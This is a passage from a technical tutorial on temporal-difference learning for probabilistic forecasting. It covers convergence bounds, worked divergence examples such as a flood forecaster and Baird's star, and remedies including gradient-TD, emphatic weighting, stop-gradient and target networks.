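The bound for TD(0) grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The original factor is 100 at γ = 0.99 and undefined at γ = 1, where its denominator is zero. Forecasting a single event requires γ = 1, so the bound doesn't apply to that case.

Cheikhi and Russo note that discounting is equivalent to the process having a constant 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. With γ = 0.9, the process would last ten steps on average. A forecasting question doesn't have a constant chance of ending. The question about Saturday's rain, for example, can't end before Saturday.

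Convergence instead depends on every sequence eventually ending. The sum of squares from rearranging 2 yᵀD(I − Q)y above contains no discount factor and doesn't require a separate parameter for each state. If no weight is redundant, any change in the weights changes some prediction, so the sum is positive for every such change. The average update then leads to a single fixed point. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy cite a 1996 book by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis for the full proof in this setting, and mention that Leonid Gurvits had proved the result independently.

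The fixed point can be much less accurate than the best fit, though. Suppose an office refuses half of all permit applications on the first day. The others wait until they are approved, each with a 1 in 198 chance per day. A learner that can't tell the first day from later ones makes the same prediction for both.

An application waits 99 days on average, counting those refused at once as zero. Most days in the training data therefore precede an approval, and the Monte Carlo learner's prediction settles at 0.995. The TD(0) learner's prediction settles at 0.5, which is right for new applications but badly wrong for every day after the first. Its root mean squared error is about 0.50, ten times the Monte Carlo learner's 0.05. This ratio grows without limit as waits get longer, so no bound on it can hold for all undiscounted problems unless the bound depends on the process. Both methods would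 be exact if the input included whether it was the first day.

### How quickly the predictions converge

Guaranteed convergence may be of little use if it takes too long. Dayan and Sejnowski showed that with learning rates of c/(n + 1) after n sequences, and a large enough c, the typical error can shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many sequences.

In the bill example, only a third of bills reach the governor. With c = 1, each new bill multiplies the expected error in the governor's prediction by 1 − 1/(3(n + 1)), so this error shrinks only as fast as 1/n^{1/3}. After a million bills, about a hundredth of the starting error remains. The faster rate requires c above 1.5. Rarely visited states therefore limit how quickly the whole set of predictions converges. It is safer to decrease the learning rates more slowly, in proportion to 1/n^r with r between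 1/2 and 1. The error then shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^{r/2} for any c.

These rates describe what happens after a very long time. For discounted TD(0), we can also use Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's argument to bound the error after a given number of steps. They showed that the average update reduces the distance between the current weights and the final weights w*. Suppose the learner draws each training state independently with on-policy weighting, keeps its weights within a fixed range that includes w*, and never changes them by more than αG in one step. Then

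average |w_{t+1} − w*|² ≤ average |w_t − w*|² − 2α(1 − γ) × average (distance from V_t to the TD limit)² + α²G²

The second term on the right is the progress toward the limit, and the last term is the cost of noise. Adding this up over N steps and choosing the constant α that gives the smallest bound leads to

average squared distance to the TD limit ≤ L G / ((1 − γ)√N)

where L is the starting distance |w_0 − w*|. If L and G are both 1 and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing an average squared distance of 0.01 takes a million steps. A learner will often need far fewer, since the bound allows for the worst process and the worst features. On the other hand, successive states in a single long record resemble each other, so the record contains less information than the same number of independent draws. A bound for that case also has to take into account how quickly the process forgets where it started.

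Cheikhi and Russo list ten papers that bound the amount of data TD needs, mostly with function approximation, including one by Bhandari and colleagues from 2018. They comment that such results show which problems need little data, but not when temporal consistency is the reason. A bound on TD alone can't show that, because the Monte Carlo method might need just as little data.

### Neural networks

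The proofs for linear predictions depend on fixed features. The learner changes each feature's weight, but the set of predictions it can represent stays the same, and so does the projection. A neural network, however, adjusts its features as it learns. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear example in which TD(0) diverges even with on-policy weighting. They called it somewhat contrived and left open whether the same could happen with a neural network.

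One convergence result for neural networks works by making them behave almost like linear predictors. Cheikhi and Russo credit Cai and colleagues (2019) with showing that TD converges to a fixed point for networks in the "neural tangent kernel" regime. In this regime, the network has so many parameters in each layer that training needs to change each one only slightly. Its predictions then stay close to

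P(x, w) ≈ P(x, w_0) + ∇_w P(x, w_0) · (w − w_0)

where w_0 is the list of starting weights. This is a weighted sum whose features are the gradients at the start of training, so the arguments for linear predictions apply approximately. The guarantee doesn't extend to a network whose features change substantially during training, and learning useful features is a large part of why people use neural networks.

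At λ = 1, a network that changes its weights only after each sequence makes exactly the supervised update, so the usual theory of gradient descent applies. That theory typically guarantees only that training approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the average error, which may not be the best fit. Still, the target is an outcome that the network's weights can't affect.

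## When learning from later predictions diverges

In TD learning, changing a weight can move the target as well as the prediction. If the target moves further than the prediction, the error grows with each correction. This can happen with only two states and one weight.

### Two predictions that share a weight

Suppose a program forecasts whether a river will flood. It multiplies a single weight, w, by the alert level, which is 1 during a flood watch and 2 during a flood warning, so it predicts w during a watch and 2w during a warning. Every watch leads to a warning. A new barrier keeps the river from ever flooding, so w = 0 would make both predictions exactly right.

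The program trains only on watches. The TD error is 2γw − w and the gradient of the watch prediction is 1, so the TD(0) update is

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = (1 + α(2γ − 1)) w

If γ is above 1/2, the multiplier is above 1, and w grows without limit unless it starts at exactly 0. Forecasting a single event requires γ = 1, so with α = 0.1 each update makes w 10% larger. Starting from w = 0.1:

| Update | Watch (w) | Warning (2w) |
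|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.220 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.242 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.266 |
| 4 | 0.146 | 0.293 |
| 5 | 0.161 | 0.322 |
| 6 | 0.177 | 0.354 |
| 7 | 0.195 | 0.390 |
| 8 | 0.214 | 0.429 |
| 9 | 0.236 | 0.472 |
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.519 |

Each update raises the watch prediction toward the warning prediction but raises the warning prediction twice as much, so the gap widens. After 17 updates the warning prediction is above 1 and no longer a valid probability. A smaller learning rate only delays this.

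Training on warnings as well solves the problem. A warning ends without a flood, so its target is 0, its error is −2w and its gradient is 2. The correction is therefore −4αw, which outweighs the +αw from the watch. Applying both corrections together shrinks w by 30% each round, to below 0.003 after ten rounds. With a small learning rate, slightly more than one warning for every four watches is enough to make w shrink.

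Training on real outcomes may not prevent divergence if warnings last longer. Suppose a watch lasts one day, but a warning has a one in ten chance of ending each day. On most warning days the target is the next day's prediction, which is also 2w, so w doesn't change. The average correction per warning day is therefore only −0.4αw. Training on one warning day for each watch day changes w by +0.6αw per pair, so w diverges. On-policy weighting would include ten warning days for each watch day, which gives a total change of −3αw.

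Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published an example like this in 1996. Their learner solves for the best-fitting weight in every round instead of taking small steps, and it counts both states equally. This method would also diverge in the flood example with long warnings, multiplying w by 1.12 each round. Sutton pointed out that their example would stop diverging if the learner sampled states by running the process, and they credit this remark with starting the work that led to their convergence theorem. They also proved that for any sampling frequencies chosen in advance, there is some process on which TD(0) diverges when γ is close enough to 1.

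### The same example with log-odds

Suppose the flood program computes log-odds of w for a watch and 2w for a warning, then converts them to probabilities with the function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). If it uses cross-entropy and again trains only on watches, the update is

w ← w + α(σ(2w) − σ(w))

At w = 0, both predictions are 50% and nothing changes. Otherwise, each update moves w further from 0, because the warning prediction is higher than the watch prediction when w is positive and lower when w is negative. With α = 1 and a starting weight of 0.2, ten updates raise the watch prediction from 55% to 78% and the warning prediction from 60% to 93%. With a starting weight of −0.2, ten updates lower them from 45% and 40% to 22% and 7%.

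This update doesn't use the true chance of a flood. Whether the river floods after 10% or 90% of watches, the predictions drift toward 1 or 0 depending only on the starting weight.

When a model outputs probabilities, its predictions cannot exceed 1, so divergence appears as a drift toward 1 that slows as it gets closer. The watch prediction takes about another hundred updates to get from 78% to 99%. By then the warning prediction is about 99.99%, so the TD error is only one percentage point, compared with five at the start and fifteen at its peak. A developer who saw the TD error shrink might conclude that training was going well, but comparing the predictions with actual floods would reveal the problem.

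Training equally on watches and on the outcomes of warnings fixes this version too. If the true chance of a flood is 70%, the predictions settle at 64% for a watch and 76% for a warning. A single weight can't make both predictions exactly right, but their average is 70%.

### Baird's star

The flood program had only one weight for two states, but TD learning can also diverge with more weights than states, as Leemon Baird showed in 1995. His example, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as a star, has five outer states that all lead to one inner state, which leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so the correct prediction is 0 for every state.

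The prediction for outer state i is w_0 + 2w_i, and the prediction for the inner state is 2w_0 + w_6. There are seven weights for six states, and the observation vectors are linearly independent, so the learner could set every prediction separately.

Suppose γ = 0.99, α = 0.01, and the weights all start at 1 except w_6, which starts at 10. Each outer prediction is then 3 and the inner prediction is 12. If the learner trains on all six states equally, one pass raises the outer predictions to about 3.80 and the inner one to about 12.88, moving all six away from 0. Training on each outer state raises the shared weight w_0, which counts double in the inner prediction. Training on the inner state barely lowers its prediction because its target is 99% of its current value.

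With further passes, the weights grow without limit, however small the learning rate. The calculation involves no randomness, so noise can't be the cause. Switching to on-policy weighting, with nothing else changed, makes TD converge, because the process spends nearly all its time in the inner state and training is then concentrated there. The star shows that linear independence, which Sutton's Theorem 2 also assumes, doesn't guarantee convergence without on-policy weighting.

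### Divergence with on-policy weighting

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's nonlinear example has three states arranged in a ring. At each step the process either stays where it is or moves to the next state, each with probability 1/2. It visits all three states equally often. Every reward is zero, so the correct predictions are again 0.

The three predictions always add up to zero, so we can plot them as a point on a plane, with the correct predictions at the center. A single parameter determines all three, and as it increases, the point moves outward along a tight spiral.

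The average TD target is another point on this surface. Averaging each state's prediction with its neighbor's halves the point's distance from the center and turns it by 60 degrees, and discounting brings it slightly closer to the center. The target is therefore always more accurate than the current predictions, but the learner can only move along the spiral. Moving forward brings it closer to the target but slightly farther from the center. The target stays 60 degrees ahead, so the learner keeps moving forward and its predictions grow without limit.

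With Monte Carlo targets, the average target would be the center itself, and the learner would move back along the spiral toward it.

The proof for linear predictions fails here because projecting two sets of predictions onto a spiral, unlike projecting them onto a line or a plane, can move them farther apart.

The example also depends on the process going around the ring in one direction. If a process moves between every pair of states equally often in both directions, the table D(I − γQ) is symmetric, and the average TD update is true gradient descent on a fixed measure of error, even for nonlinear predictions. This exception doesn't cover forecasts of a single event, because evidence accumulates and the forecaster doesn't go back to knowing less.

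### The deadly triad

The flood example and Baird's star both combine function approximation, bootstrapping, and off-policy weighting. Sutton named this combination the *deadly triad*. If the predictions are linear, removing any one of the three prevents this kind of divergence.

Without function approximation, the flood program would store separate numbers for watches and warnings. If the stored number for warnings is 0.2, training on watches moves the watch prediction to 0.2, where it stays. The prediction is stable but wrong, because the program never trains on warnings to correct the 0.2.

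Without bootstrapping, the target for a watch is the outcome, 0, which doesn't depend on w, so each update shrinks w by a tenth. Uneven sampling can still affect which states the learner fits best, but it doesn't change the target.

The learner can also bootstrap less by using a λ above 0. Without discounting, the target for a watch is then (1 − λ) × 2w + λ × 0, so each update changes w by α(1 − 2λ)w. When λ is above 1/2, w shrinks even if the program trains only on watches.

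With on-policy weighting, every watch in the training data comes with the warning that followed it, so the program also trains the prediction it used as a target. A prediction that is too high is therefore eventually compared with the outcome.

Two members of the triad may be enough to cause instability, as a footnote in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. The ring combines only function approximation and bootstrapping, so it is a counterexample to the *Survey*'s claim that any two members "can be combined safely." For nonlinear predictions, giving up bootstrapping or using a table still removes the instability, but on-policy weighting doesn't guarantee stability in general.

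On-policy training may still help in practice. The *Survey* contrasts Baird's star with TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's successful backgammon program. TD-Gammon used a neural network and bootstrapping, but its training was on-policy because it learned to predict the results of its own play from games against itself.

### Gradient-TD methods

Ordinary TD learning can diverge because its updates don't follow the slope of any fixed measure of error. Sutton, Csaba Szepesvári and Hamid Maei introduced the first *gradient-TD* method in 2008 to give TD learning such a measure. Gradient-TD methods minimize the squared *projected Bellman error*, the squared distance between the two sides of the projected Bellman equation, V and ΠTV. This error is zero at the TD fixed point.

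For linear predictions, let x be the present observation, x′ the next one, and δ the TD error. The quantity to minimize is

E[δx]ᵀ E[xxᵀ]⁻¹ E[δx]

and, up to a factor of 2, its downhill direction is

E[(x − γx′)xᵀ] v, where v = E[xxᵀ]⁻¹ E[δx]

This is a product of averages, two of which depend on the next state. Multiplying single samples from the same transition would give a biased result. The learner therefore keeps v as a second set of weights and updates both sets after each transition:

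v ← v + β(δ − v·x)x

w ← w + α(x − γx′)(v·x)

The first line is the Widrow-Hoff rule with the TD error in place of the outcome, so v learns to predict the TD error from the current observation. It has its own learning rate, β, and should learn faster than w.

In the original flood example, x = 1, x′ = 2 and γ = 1. The TD error is w, so v approaches w, and the main update becomes w ← w − αw. The weight now shrinks by a tenth with each update, although the program still trains only on watches.

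The weight would shrink to 0 even if every warning ended in a flood, because 0 is the only weight that makes the watch and warning predictions equal and the program never receives an outcome that would contradict it. Gradient-TD methods make training stable, but they can't make up for missing outcomes.

Gradient-TD methods require roughly twice as much computation as ordinary TD learning and can be slow. On a seven-state version of Baird's star, one of them quickly brought the projected error close to zero, but the predictions still had an error of almost 2 after 1,000 iterations. Researchers have extended these methods to neural networks, and the rules in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* belong to this family.

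### Emphatic weighting

Another remedy keeps the ordinary TD error but gives some updates more weight than others. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, showed that this can make the average update stable for linear predictions under off-policy training. The one-step version is

M_t = γ ρ_{t−1} M_{t−1} + I_t

w ← w + α M_t ρ_t δ_t x_t

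The *interest* I_t is how much accuracy matters at step t. The ratio ρ_t is the probability of the chosen action in the process being predicted, divided by its probability in the process that produced the data. The *emphasis* M_t carries weight forward from a state to the states that supply its targets.

Suppose the flood program needs to be accurate only for watches, so the interest is 1 for a watch and 0 for a warning. Both ratios are 1 because the data come from the process the program is predicting. The emphasis is 1 for the watch, and with γ = 1 it carries over in full to the warning. The program then trains on both, and w shrinks by 3αw per round. This works only if the data include what happened after the warnings.

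Unlike gradient-TD, emphatic TD needs only one set of weights and one learning rate. *On Convergence of Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) proved that it converges for linear predictions of discounted rewards with finitely many states.

The ratios can cause trouble in practice because they multiply along a sequence. Suppose the data come from a program that chooses between two actions at random, while the process being predicted always takes the same one. The ratio at each step is 2 or 0. After ten steps, the product is 1,024 in one sequence out of 1,024 and 0 in all the others. The product averages 1, but a learner would get almost all its information from rare, huge updates. The emphatic method converges in theory on the seven-state star, but its updates vary so much that it is nearly impossible to get consistent results from simulations.

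*A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* (Ghiassian, Rafiee and Sutton, 2017) compared emphatic TD with TD(0) on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. Emphatic TD reached a lower final error with both on-policy and off-policy training. TD(0)'s error briefly fell even lower before rising again, and emphatic TD learned significantly more slowly in the off-policy case.

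### How often divergence happens

Many successful programs combine all three parts of the triad. One is the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games by estimating the value of each possible action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that DQN uses a neural network, takes its targets from later estimates, and learns from stored experience that may not match its current way of playing.

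To find out why this works, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They ran 336 combinations of settings three times each on every game. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no correct value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude. They called any estimate beyond that bound *soft divergence*.

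No run diverged without limit. But soft divergence occurred in 61% of the runs that used ordinary Q-learning, whose target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next action that looks best. Estimates often grew past a million and then fell back below 100.

The researchers reproduced this pattern with the predictions w and 2w by introducing a second adjustable number, u, which changed them to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). When both states were trained equally, the predictions still grew at first but then returned to the correct value of 0. The growth may stop because adjusting u means the later prediction no longer has to be exactly twice the earlier one.

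Changing each part of the triad had a measurable effect on Q-learning:

| Change | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Using 10 rewards before the later estimate instead of 1 | 94% → 21% |
| Sampling more heavily from experiences with large TD errors | 52% → 77% |
| Using larger networks | 53% → 67% |

Larger networks were less stable but played better. The instability surprised the researchers, who had expected a larger network to behave more like a table, with less interference between states.

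Part of the 61% comes from choosing actions rather than from the triad. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and Q-learning uses it as a target. A variant that reduced this bias without using a separate network to evaluate the chosen action had soft divergence in 33% of runs. A forecaster that only predicts doesn't pick the highest estimate, so 33% may be a closer guide to its risk, though Atari games differ from forecasting in many other ways. Taking the targets from an older copy of the network also helped, as the next section explains.

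Soft divergence generally went with poor scores, but some runs with estimates around 1,000 still played fairly well. Van Hasselt and colleagues took this to mean that the estimates were too high but still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. A correct ranking wouldn't be enough for a forecaster, because the probabilities themselves have to be accurate.

These experiments used small networks, with at most 512 units in the hidden layer before the output, and there seems to be no comparable count of divergence for the much larger networks used today. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly treats divergence as a known danger rather than measuring how common it is. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) cites 2021 research that found off-policy divergence with neural networks, even when they started with mildly pretrained representations.

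## Stop-gradient and target networks

If Monday's forecast is 50% and Tuesday's is 75%, a learner could reduce the difference by raising Monday's forecast, lowering Tuesday's, or both. TD learning tries to correct only Monday's, because Tuesday's forecast uses an extra day of evidence. Moving Tuesday's forecast toward Monday's would discard some of that evidence.

By default, software that trains neural networks to minimize the squared difference between the two forecasts adjusts both of them, not just the earlier one.

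### The semi-gradient update

The squared TD error for one step, with a factor of ½ for convenience, is

½ (P_{t+1} − P_t)²

Both predictions depend on the weights, so gradient descent on this error gives

Δw = α (P_{t+1} − P_t) (∇_w P_t − ∇_w P_{t+1})

TD(0) leaves out the second gradient:

Δw = α (P_{t+1} − P_t) ∇_w P_t

Researchers call this a *semi-gradient* update because it keeps only part of the gradient. Lee and He (2019) point out in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning* that the remaining part isn't the gradient of the squared error or of any other objective.

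We can check this with a table that stores one number, a, for Monday and another, b, for Tuesday. On average, TD(0) changes a in proportion to b − a, and changes b in proportion to the average outcome minus b. If both changes were slopes of a single function, the effect of b on the change in a would equal the effect of a on the change in b, because the order of the two derivatives doesn't matter. But raising b increases the change in a, while raising a doesn't affect the change in b, so no function has these slopes.

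Sutton justified leaving out the second gradient by starting from the ideal objective, which is to minimize the squared difference between P_t and the true expected outcome at that point. The true expected outcome doesn't depend on the weights, so only P_t has a gradient. The learner doesn't know the expected outcome, so it has to substitute something else. Substituting z gives the supervised update, and substituting P_{t+1} gives TD(0). TD(0) therefore treats P_{t+1} as a constant, like the expected outcome it replaces.

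Programmers implement the semi-gradient update with an operation called *stop-gradient*, which leaves the later prediction's value unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when computing derivatives. The loss is the same with or without stop-gradient (about 0.031 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.75), so a developer can't tell from the loss whether training will move one forecast or both.

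Stop-gradient prevents training from adjusting the later prediction to reduce the disagreement, but the later prediction can still move. When the two predictions share weights, correcting the earlier one can also change the later one. In the flood example, the later prediction moved twice as far as the earlier one.

### What happens when both forecasts move

Suppose that on Monday the chance of rain on Saturday is 50%, and that Tuesday's evidence will change it to 90% or 10% with equal probability. A program stores three forecasts: m for Monday, h for Tuesday if there are clouds that suggest rain, and l for Tuesday if there are not.

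The program trains Tuesday's forecasts on the actual weather, using squared error. It also has a consistency loss, the squared difference between Monday's forecast and Tuesday's, with the same weight. If the programmer forgets the stop-gradient, the lowest total loss is where

h = (0.9 + m)/2, l = (0.1 + m)/2, m = (h + l)/2

The solution is m = 0.5, h = 0.7 and l = 0.3. The program says 70% on days when the chance of rain is 90%, and 30% when it is 10%. These forecasts have a lower total loss than the correct ones:

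| Average loss | Tuesday's forecasts 0.9 and 0.1 | Tuesday's forecasts 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Against the outcome | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Between the two days | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Training would therefore move away from the correct forecasts even if it started there.

This mistake is hard to spot from the forecasts alone. Monday's 50% is right, and it equals the average of 70% and 30%, so the forecasts are consistent. They would also pass Augenblick and Rabin's test, since the average squared movement and the fall in stated uncertainty are both 0.04. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare Tuesday's forecasts with the weather.

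To see where the information goes, we can split the average squared difference into two parts:

E[(P_{t+1} − P_t)²] = (E[P_{t+1}] − P_t)² + Var(P_{t+1})

The first part measures inconsistency, which training should reduce. The second measures how much Tuesday's forecast depends on Tuesday's evidence. For the correct forecasts, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.16, so the whole consistency loss is a penalty for using Tuesday's evidence. With stop-gradient, training can't reduce the second part by changing Tuesday's forecasts. They settle at 0.9 and 0.1, and Monday's forecast settles at their average.

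Giving the consistency loss less weight reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. If its weight is c times that of the outcome loss, Tuesday's forecasts end up 0.4/(1 + c) away from 50%. With c = 1/9 they are 86% and 14%, and with c = 3 they are 60% and 40%.

Cross-entropy can make the program overconfident, whereas squared error made it too cautious. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% on both days, and Tuesday brings no new evidence. The cross-entropy between two forecasts of 70% is about 0.61, but between two forecasts of 100% it is zero. Training that can move both forecasts can therefore reduce the consistency loss by making both more extreme. With equal weights on the two losses, the forecasts settle at about 90%.

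### Residual gradients and double sampling

Leemon Baird, whose star example showed that TD learning can diverge, also studied a method that keeps both gradients. Lee and He describe this *residual method*, also known as the residual-gradient method, as gradient descent on the squared *Bellman error*. For forecasts of a single event, the Bellman error is

E[P_{t+1} | s_t] − P_t

This is the inconsistency alone. In the rain example, it is zero for the correct forecasts because the averaging comes before the squaring, so minimizing it would leave those forecasts at 0.9 and 0.1.

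The method is attractive because it is stable. It moves down the slope of a fixed measure of error, so small enough steps should keep reducing that error. In the flood example, where the predictions are w and 2w and every watch leads to a warning, the Bellman error is w. The residual update is w ← w − αw, which shrinks the weight even when the program trains only on watches.

The difficulty is estimating the gradient from data. For a state s_t, gradient descent on the squared Bellman error gives

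Δw = α (E[P_{t+1}] − P_t) (∇_w P_t − E[∇_w P_{t+1}])

This multiplies one average over next states by another. If the learner uses the same next state to estimate both, it estimates the average of the product, which generally differs from the product of the averages.

In the rain example, suppose the forecasts are correct and Tuesday turns out promising. The TD error is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and using the same Tuesday for both parts pushes the 90% forecast down. This happens after every promising Tuesday, and every unpromising Tuesday similarly pushes the 10% forecast up. These updates lead to forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3.

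Suppose the learner could sample two independent Tuesdays following the same Monday, taking the TD error from one and the gradient from the other. When the gradient comes from a promising Tuesday, the TD error is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, so the updates to the 90% forecast cancel on average.

This requirement is known as the *double-sampling* problem. A forecaster with a simulator can restart it from Monday to draw a second Tuesday, but a forecaster of real events observes only one. Lee and He write that drawing two samples is hardly possible in most real applications. One sample is enough when the next state is certain, as in the flood example, but then the next day adds no new information.

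Even with perfect estimates, the residual method can make a later prediction less accurate so that an earlier one looks more consistent with it. In the legislature example with one shared number for committee and floor, TD(0) settles at 0.3 for that number and at the correct 0.9 for bills with the governor. Minimizing the squared Bellman error with on-policy weighting also gives 0.3 for the shared number, but it lowers the prediction for bills with the governor to about 0.71. This reduces the mismatch on the floor, where the shared number can't be consistent with what follows.

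### Computing both predictions with the same weights

Most programs change their weights after every observation, so Tuesday's published forecast may come from older weights than Wednesday's. The designer must therefore choose which version of the weights should produce the two predictions. This choice doesn't arise if the weights change only after a sequence ends.

Suppose a program makes forecasts by multiplying a barometer reading by a single weight. The weight starts at 0.5, and the reading is 1 on Monday and 1.5 from Tuesday on, so the forecasts are 0.5 on Monday and 0.75 on Tuesday. The TD error is 0.25, and with λ = 0 and α = 0.2, the update raises the weight to 0.55.

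Wednesday's reading is the same as Tuesday's, so it gives no reason to change the forecast. But the new weight gives 0.55 × 1.5 = 0.825. If the learner compares this with Tuesday's published 0.75, it measures a rise of 0.075 and raises the weight again, in response to a change it caused itself. At this learning rate the effect fades, because each false change is 45% of the one before. At α = 0.5, each is 12.5% larger than the last, and Thursday's forecast is about 1.15.

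Sutton's 1988 rule avoids this by recomputing the earlier prediction. With P(x, w) for the prediction that weights w give for observation x, the TD error is

P(x_{t+1}, w_t) − P(x_t, w_t)

On Wednesday the TD error is 0.825 − 0.825 = 0, so the weight stays the same. Only a change in the observations can now make the error nonzero.

Sutton thought that comparing predictions from different weights was probably undesirable and could lead to instability in extreme cases. Traces make such cases more likely. With λ = 1 and an unchanging observation, the trace keeps growing, so in a long enough sequence even a small learning rate will make each false change larger than the last. Samuel's checkers program and Sutton's Adaptive Heuristic Critic used the same weights for the two predictions, but John Holland's bucket brigade (a method for passing credit between rules) and a 1983 learning system by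 Sutton, Andrew Barto and Charles Anderson did not.

The learner computes both predictions with the same weights, w_t, but treats the later one as a constant, so it uses only the gradient of the earlier one.

### Collapse in self-supervised learning

Stop-gradient is also common in *self-supervised learning*, which trains programs on images or video without labels. The program takes two views of the same thing, such as two crops of one photograph. An *encoder* turns each view into a list of numbers, and a *predictor* estimates the second list from the first. The lists are meant to capture what the photograph shows, so that other programs can use them.

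The encoder can make this prediction perfect by giving every image the same list. Researchers call this *collapse*. To prevent it, they often apply stop-gradient to the second list, or compute that list with a moving average of the encoder's past weights.

Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) analyzed both remedies in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*. They proved that when the encoder and predictor are linear, ordinary gradient descent on the squared difference always ends in collapse. A likely reason is that halving all the encoder's outputs halves both sides of the comparison and cuts the squared difference to a quarter, without making the program any better at predicting.

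With stop-gradient or a moving average, training generally doesn't minimize the original objective or any other smooth function. Ponce and colleagues proved this by comparing cross-derivatives, as in the example with a and b above. In the linear case, they proved that the useful resting points are generally stable, so training that starts close to one will return to it, but they didn't prove that training gets close to one in the first place. In 10,000 simulations with very small linear models, training avoided collapse 92.8% of the time with a moving average and 82.0% of the time with stop-gradient.

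They also trained a larger network on video for 300,000 steps. Its weights never settled with either remedy. Its accuracy at recognizing actions rose at first, then fell late in training with stop-gradient and leveled off with the moving average.

Stop-gradient alone may not prevent collapse. Chen and He, who designed the self-supervised method SimSiam, suggested that stop-gradient works by alternating between fitting the encoder to fixed targets and recomputing those targets. But they acknowledged that this doesn't fully explain how SimSiam avoids collapse. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) reports that training fails completely when it uses neither a predictor nor a moving average.

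A program can reduce disagreement between forecasts, or between its outputs for two crops of a photograph, by discarding information. But Tuesday's forecast uses more evidence than Monday's, while neither crop provides more evidence than the other. Forecasts can also be trained on actual outcomes. Because Tuesday's forecasts were trained partly on the weather, they moved closer together, to 0.7 and 0.3, instead of collapsing to a single number.

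Correcting a program that makes the same forecast in every state also requires outcomes, rather than stop-gradient. Ponce and colleagues' programs only had to avoid encoding everything the same way, but a forecaster's forecasts also have to match how often the event happens.

### Target networks

With stop-gradient, the later prediction is a constant within each update, but it can be different at the next update because the weights have changed. A *target network* is an older or averaged copy of the model that supplies the targets, so that they change more slowly. If θ stands for the copy's weights, the update is

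w ← w + α [P(x_{t+1}, θ) − P(x_t, w)] ∇_w P(x_t, w)

Lee and He describe three ways to update the copy. In the periodic version, the learner sets θ equal to w after every k updates and leaves it alone in between. In the averaging version, it moves θ a small fraction β of the way toward w each time:

θ ← θ + β (w − θ)

With β = 0.004, half of the copy's weight comes from about the last 170 updates. The symmetric version has two sets of weights, and each supplies the other's targets.

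A target network also departs from Sutton's same-weights rule, but it computes the later forecast with older weights, whereas the barometer example used newer ones. In that example, the error included the effect of the learner's last weight change, so the update repeated that change. If the learner had kept a copy with the original weight of 0.5, Wednesday's target would have been 0.75 while its current forecast for Tuesday was 0.825. The error would have been −0.075, which would have moved the weight back toward 0.5.

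#### Each frozen period as a regression

While θ is frozen, every target is a fixed number, so the learner is doing ordinary supervised learning with the old copy's predictions as labels. For a model whose prediction is a weighted sum, this is least-squares regression. If the learner finishes the regression before copying, each round performs the operation ΠT from earlier, which computes the average target for every state and then finds the closest predictions the model can represent. Copying after every update gives ordinary TD learning.

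We could run a forecasting model this way by calendar month. The January model provides labels for the training questions that haven't yet reached their last forecast, and the actual outcomes are the labels for the last forecasts. We train the new model on these labels for a month. It then becomes the February model and provides the next set of labels.

The drawback is that outcomes take longer to affect early predictions. If the learner stores a separate prediction for each day and uses λ = 0, an outcome's effect reaches only one day further back per round. For a 30-day question with 10,000 updates between copies, the learner needs 290,000 updates before the outcome can affect the first day's prediction. A higher λ shortens this delay.

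#### DQN

Target networks became popular through DQN, the Atari-playing program that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2013 and described more fully in 2015. Lee and He credit the 2015 article with the first use of target networks in reinforcement learning. DQN periodically copied its network and used the copy to estimate the value of the best next action. It also used *experience replay*, storing past moves and training on random samples of them.

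Mnih and colleagues tested the program with each of these parts removed. Its scores on two of the games were:

| Version | Breakout | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Replay and target network | 317 | 2,894 |
| Replay only | 241 | 823 |
| Target network only | 10 | 1,003 |
| Neither | 3 | 276 |

The target network helped in both games, but experience replay helped far more on Breakout. Van Hasselt and colleagues later found that computing targets with an older copy of the network also made soft divergence less common.

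Both results come from programs that choose actions, so they don't measure how much a target network would help a program that only predicts. Other reinforcement-learning programs adopted target networks, some with moving averages instead of periodic copies. The next section describes the cross-entropy loss that Maystre and colleagues use for language models, which also takes its targets from a separate reference model.

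### Why freezing the targets may not be enough

The flood program predicts w during a watch and 2w during a warning, and it diverges if it trains only on watches. Suppose we give it a target network with weight θ. The target for a watch is then 2γθ, which stays fixed while the program trains, so w settles at 2γθ. The program then copies w into θ and trains again.

Each completed round therefore multiplies the weight by 2γ. With γ = 1, the weight doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.8, at which point the warning prediction is 1.6. Freezing the targets lets the weight converge within each round, but it still diverges over successive rounds.

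It does diverge more slowly for a given number of updates. If the program makes k updates before copying, the weight grows by a factor of 2 − (1 − α)^k per round. With α = 0.1, 50 updates have the following effect:

| Updates between copies | Growth of w over 50 updates |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary TD) | 117 times |
| 10 | 12 times |
| 50 | 2 times |

A developer who trained for a short time might think that the target network had fixed the problem.

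Freezing the targets isn't always enough, even when the program trains on every state, including the warnings. The last section's example with long warnings amounts to using a target network and running each regression to completion, and each round still multiplied w by 1.12.

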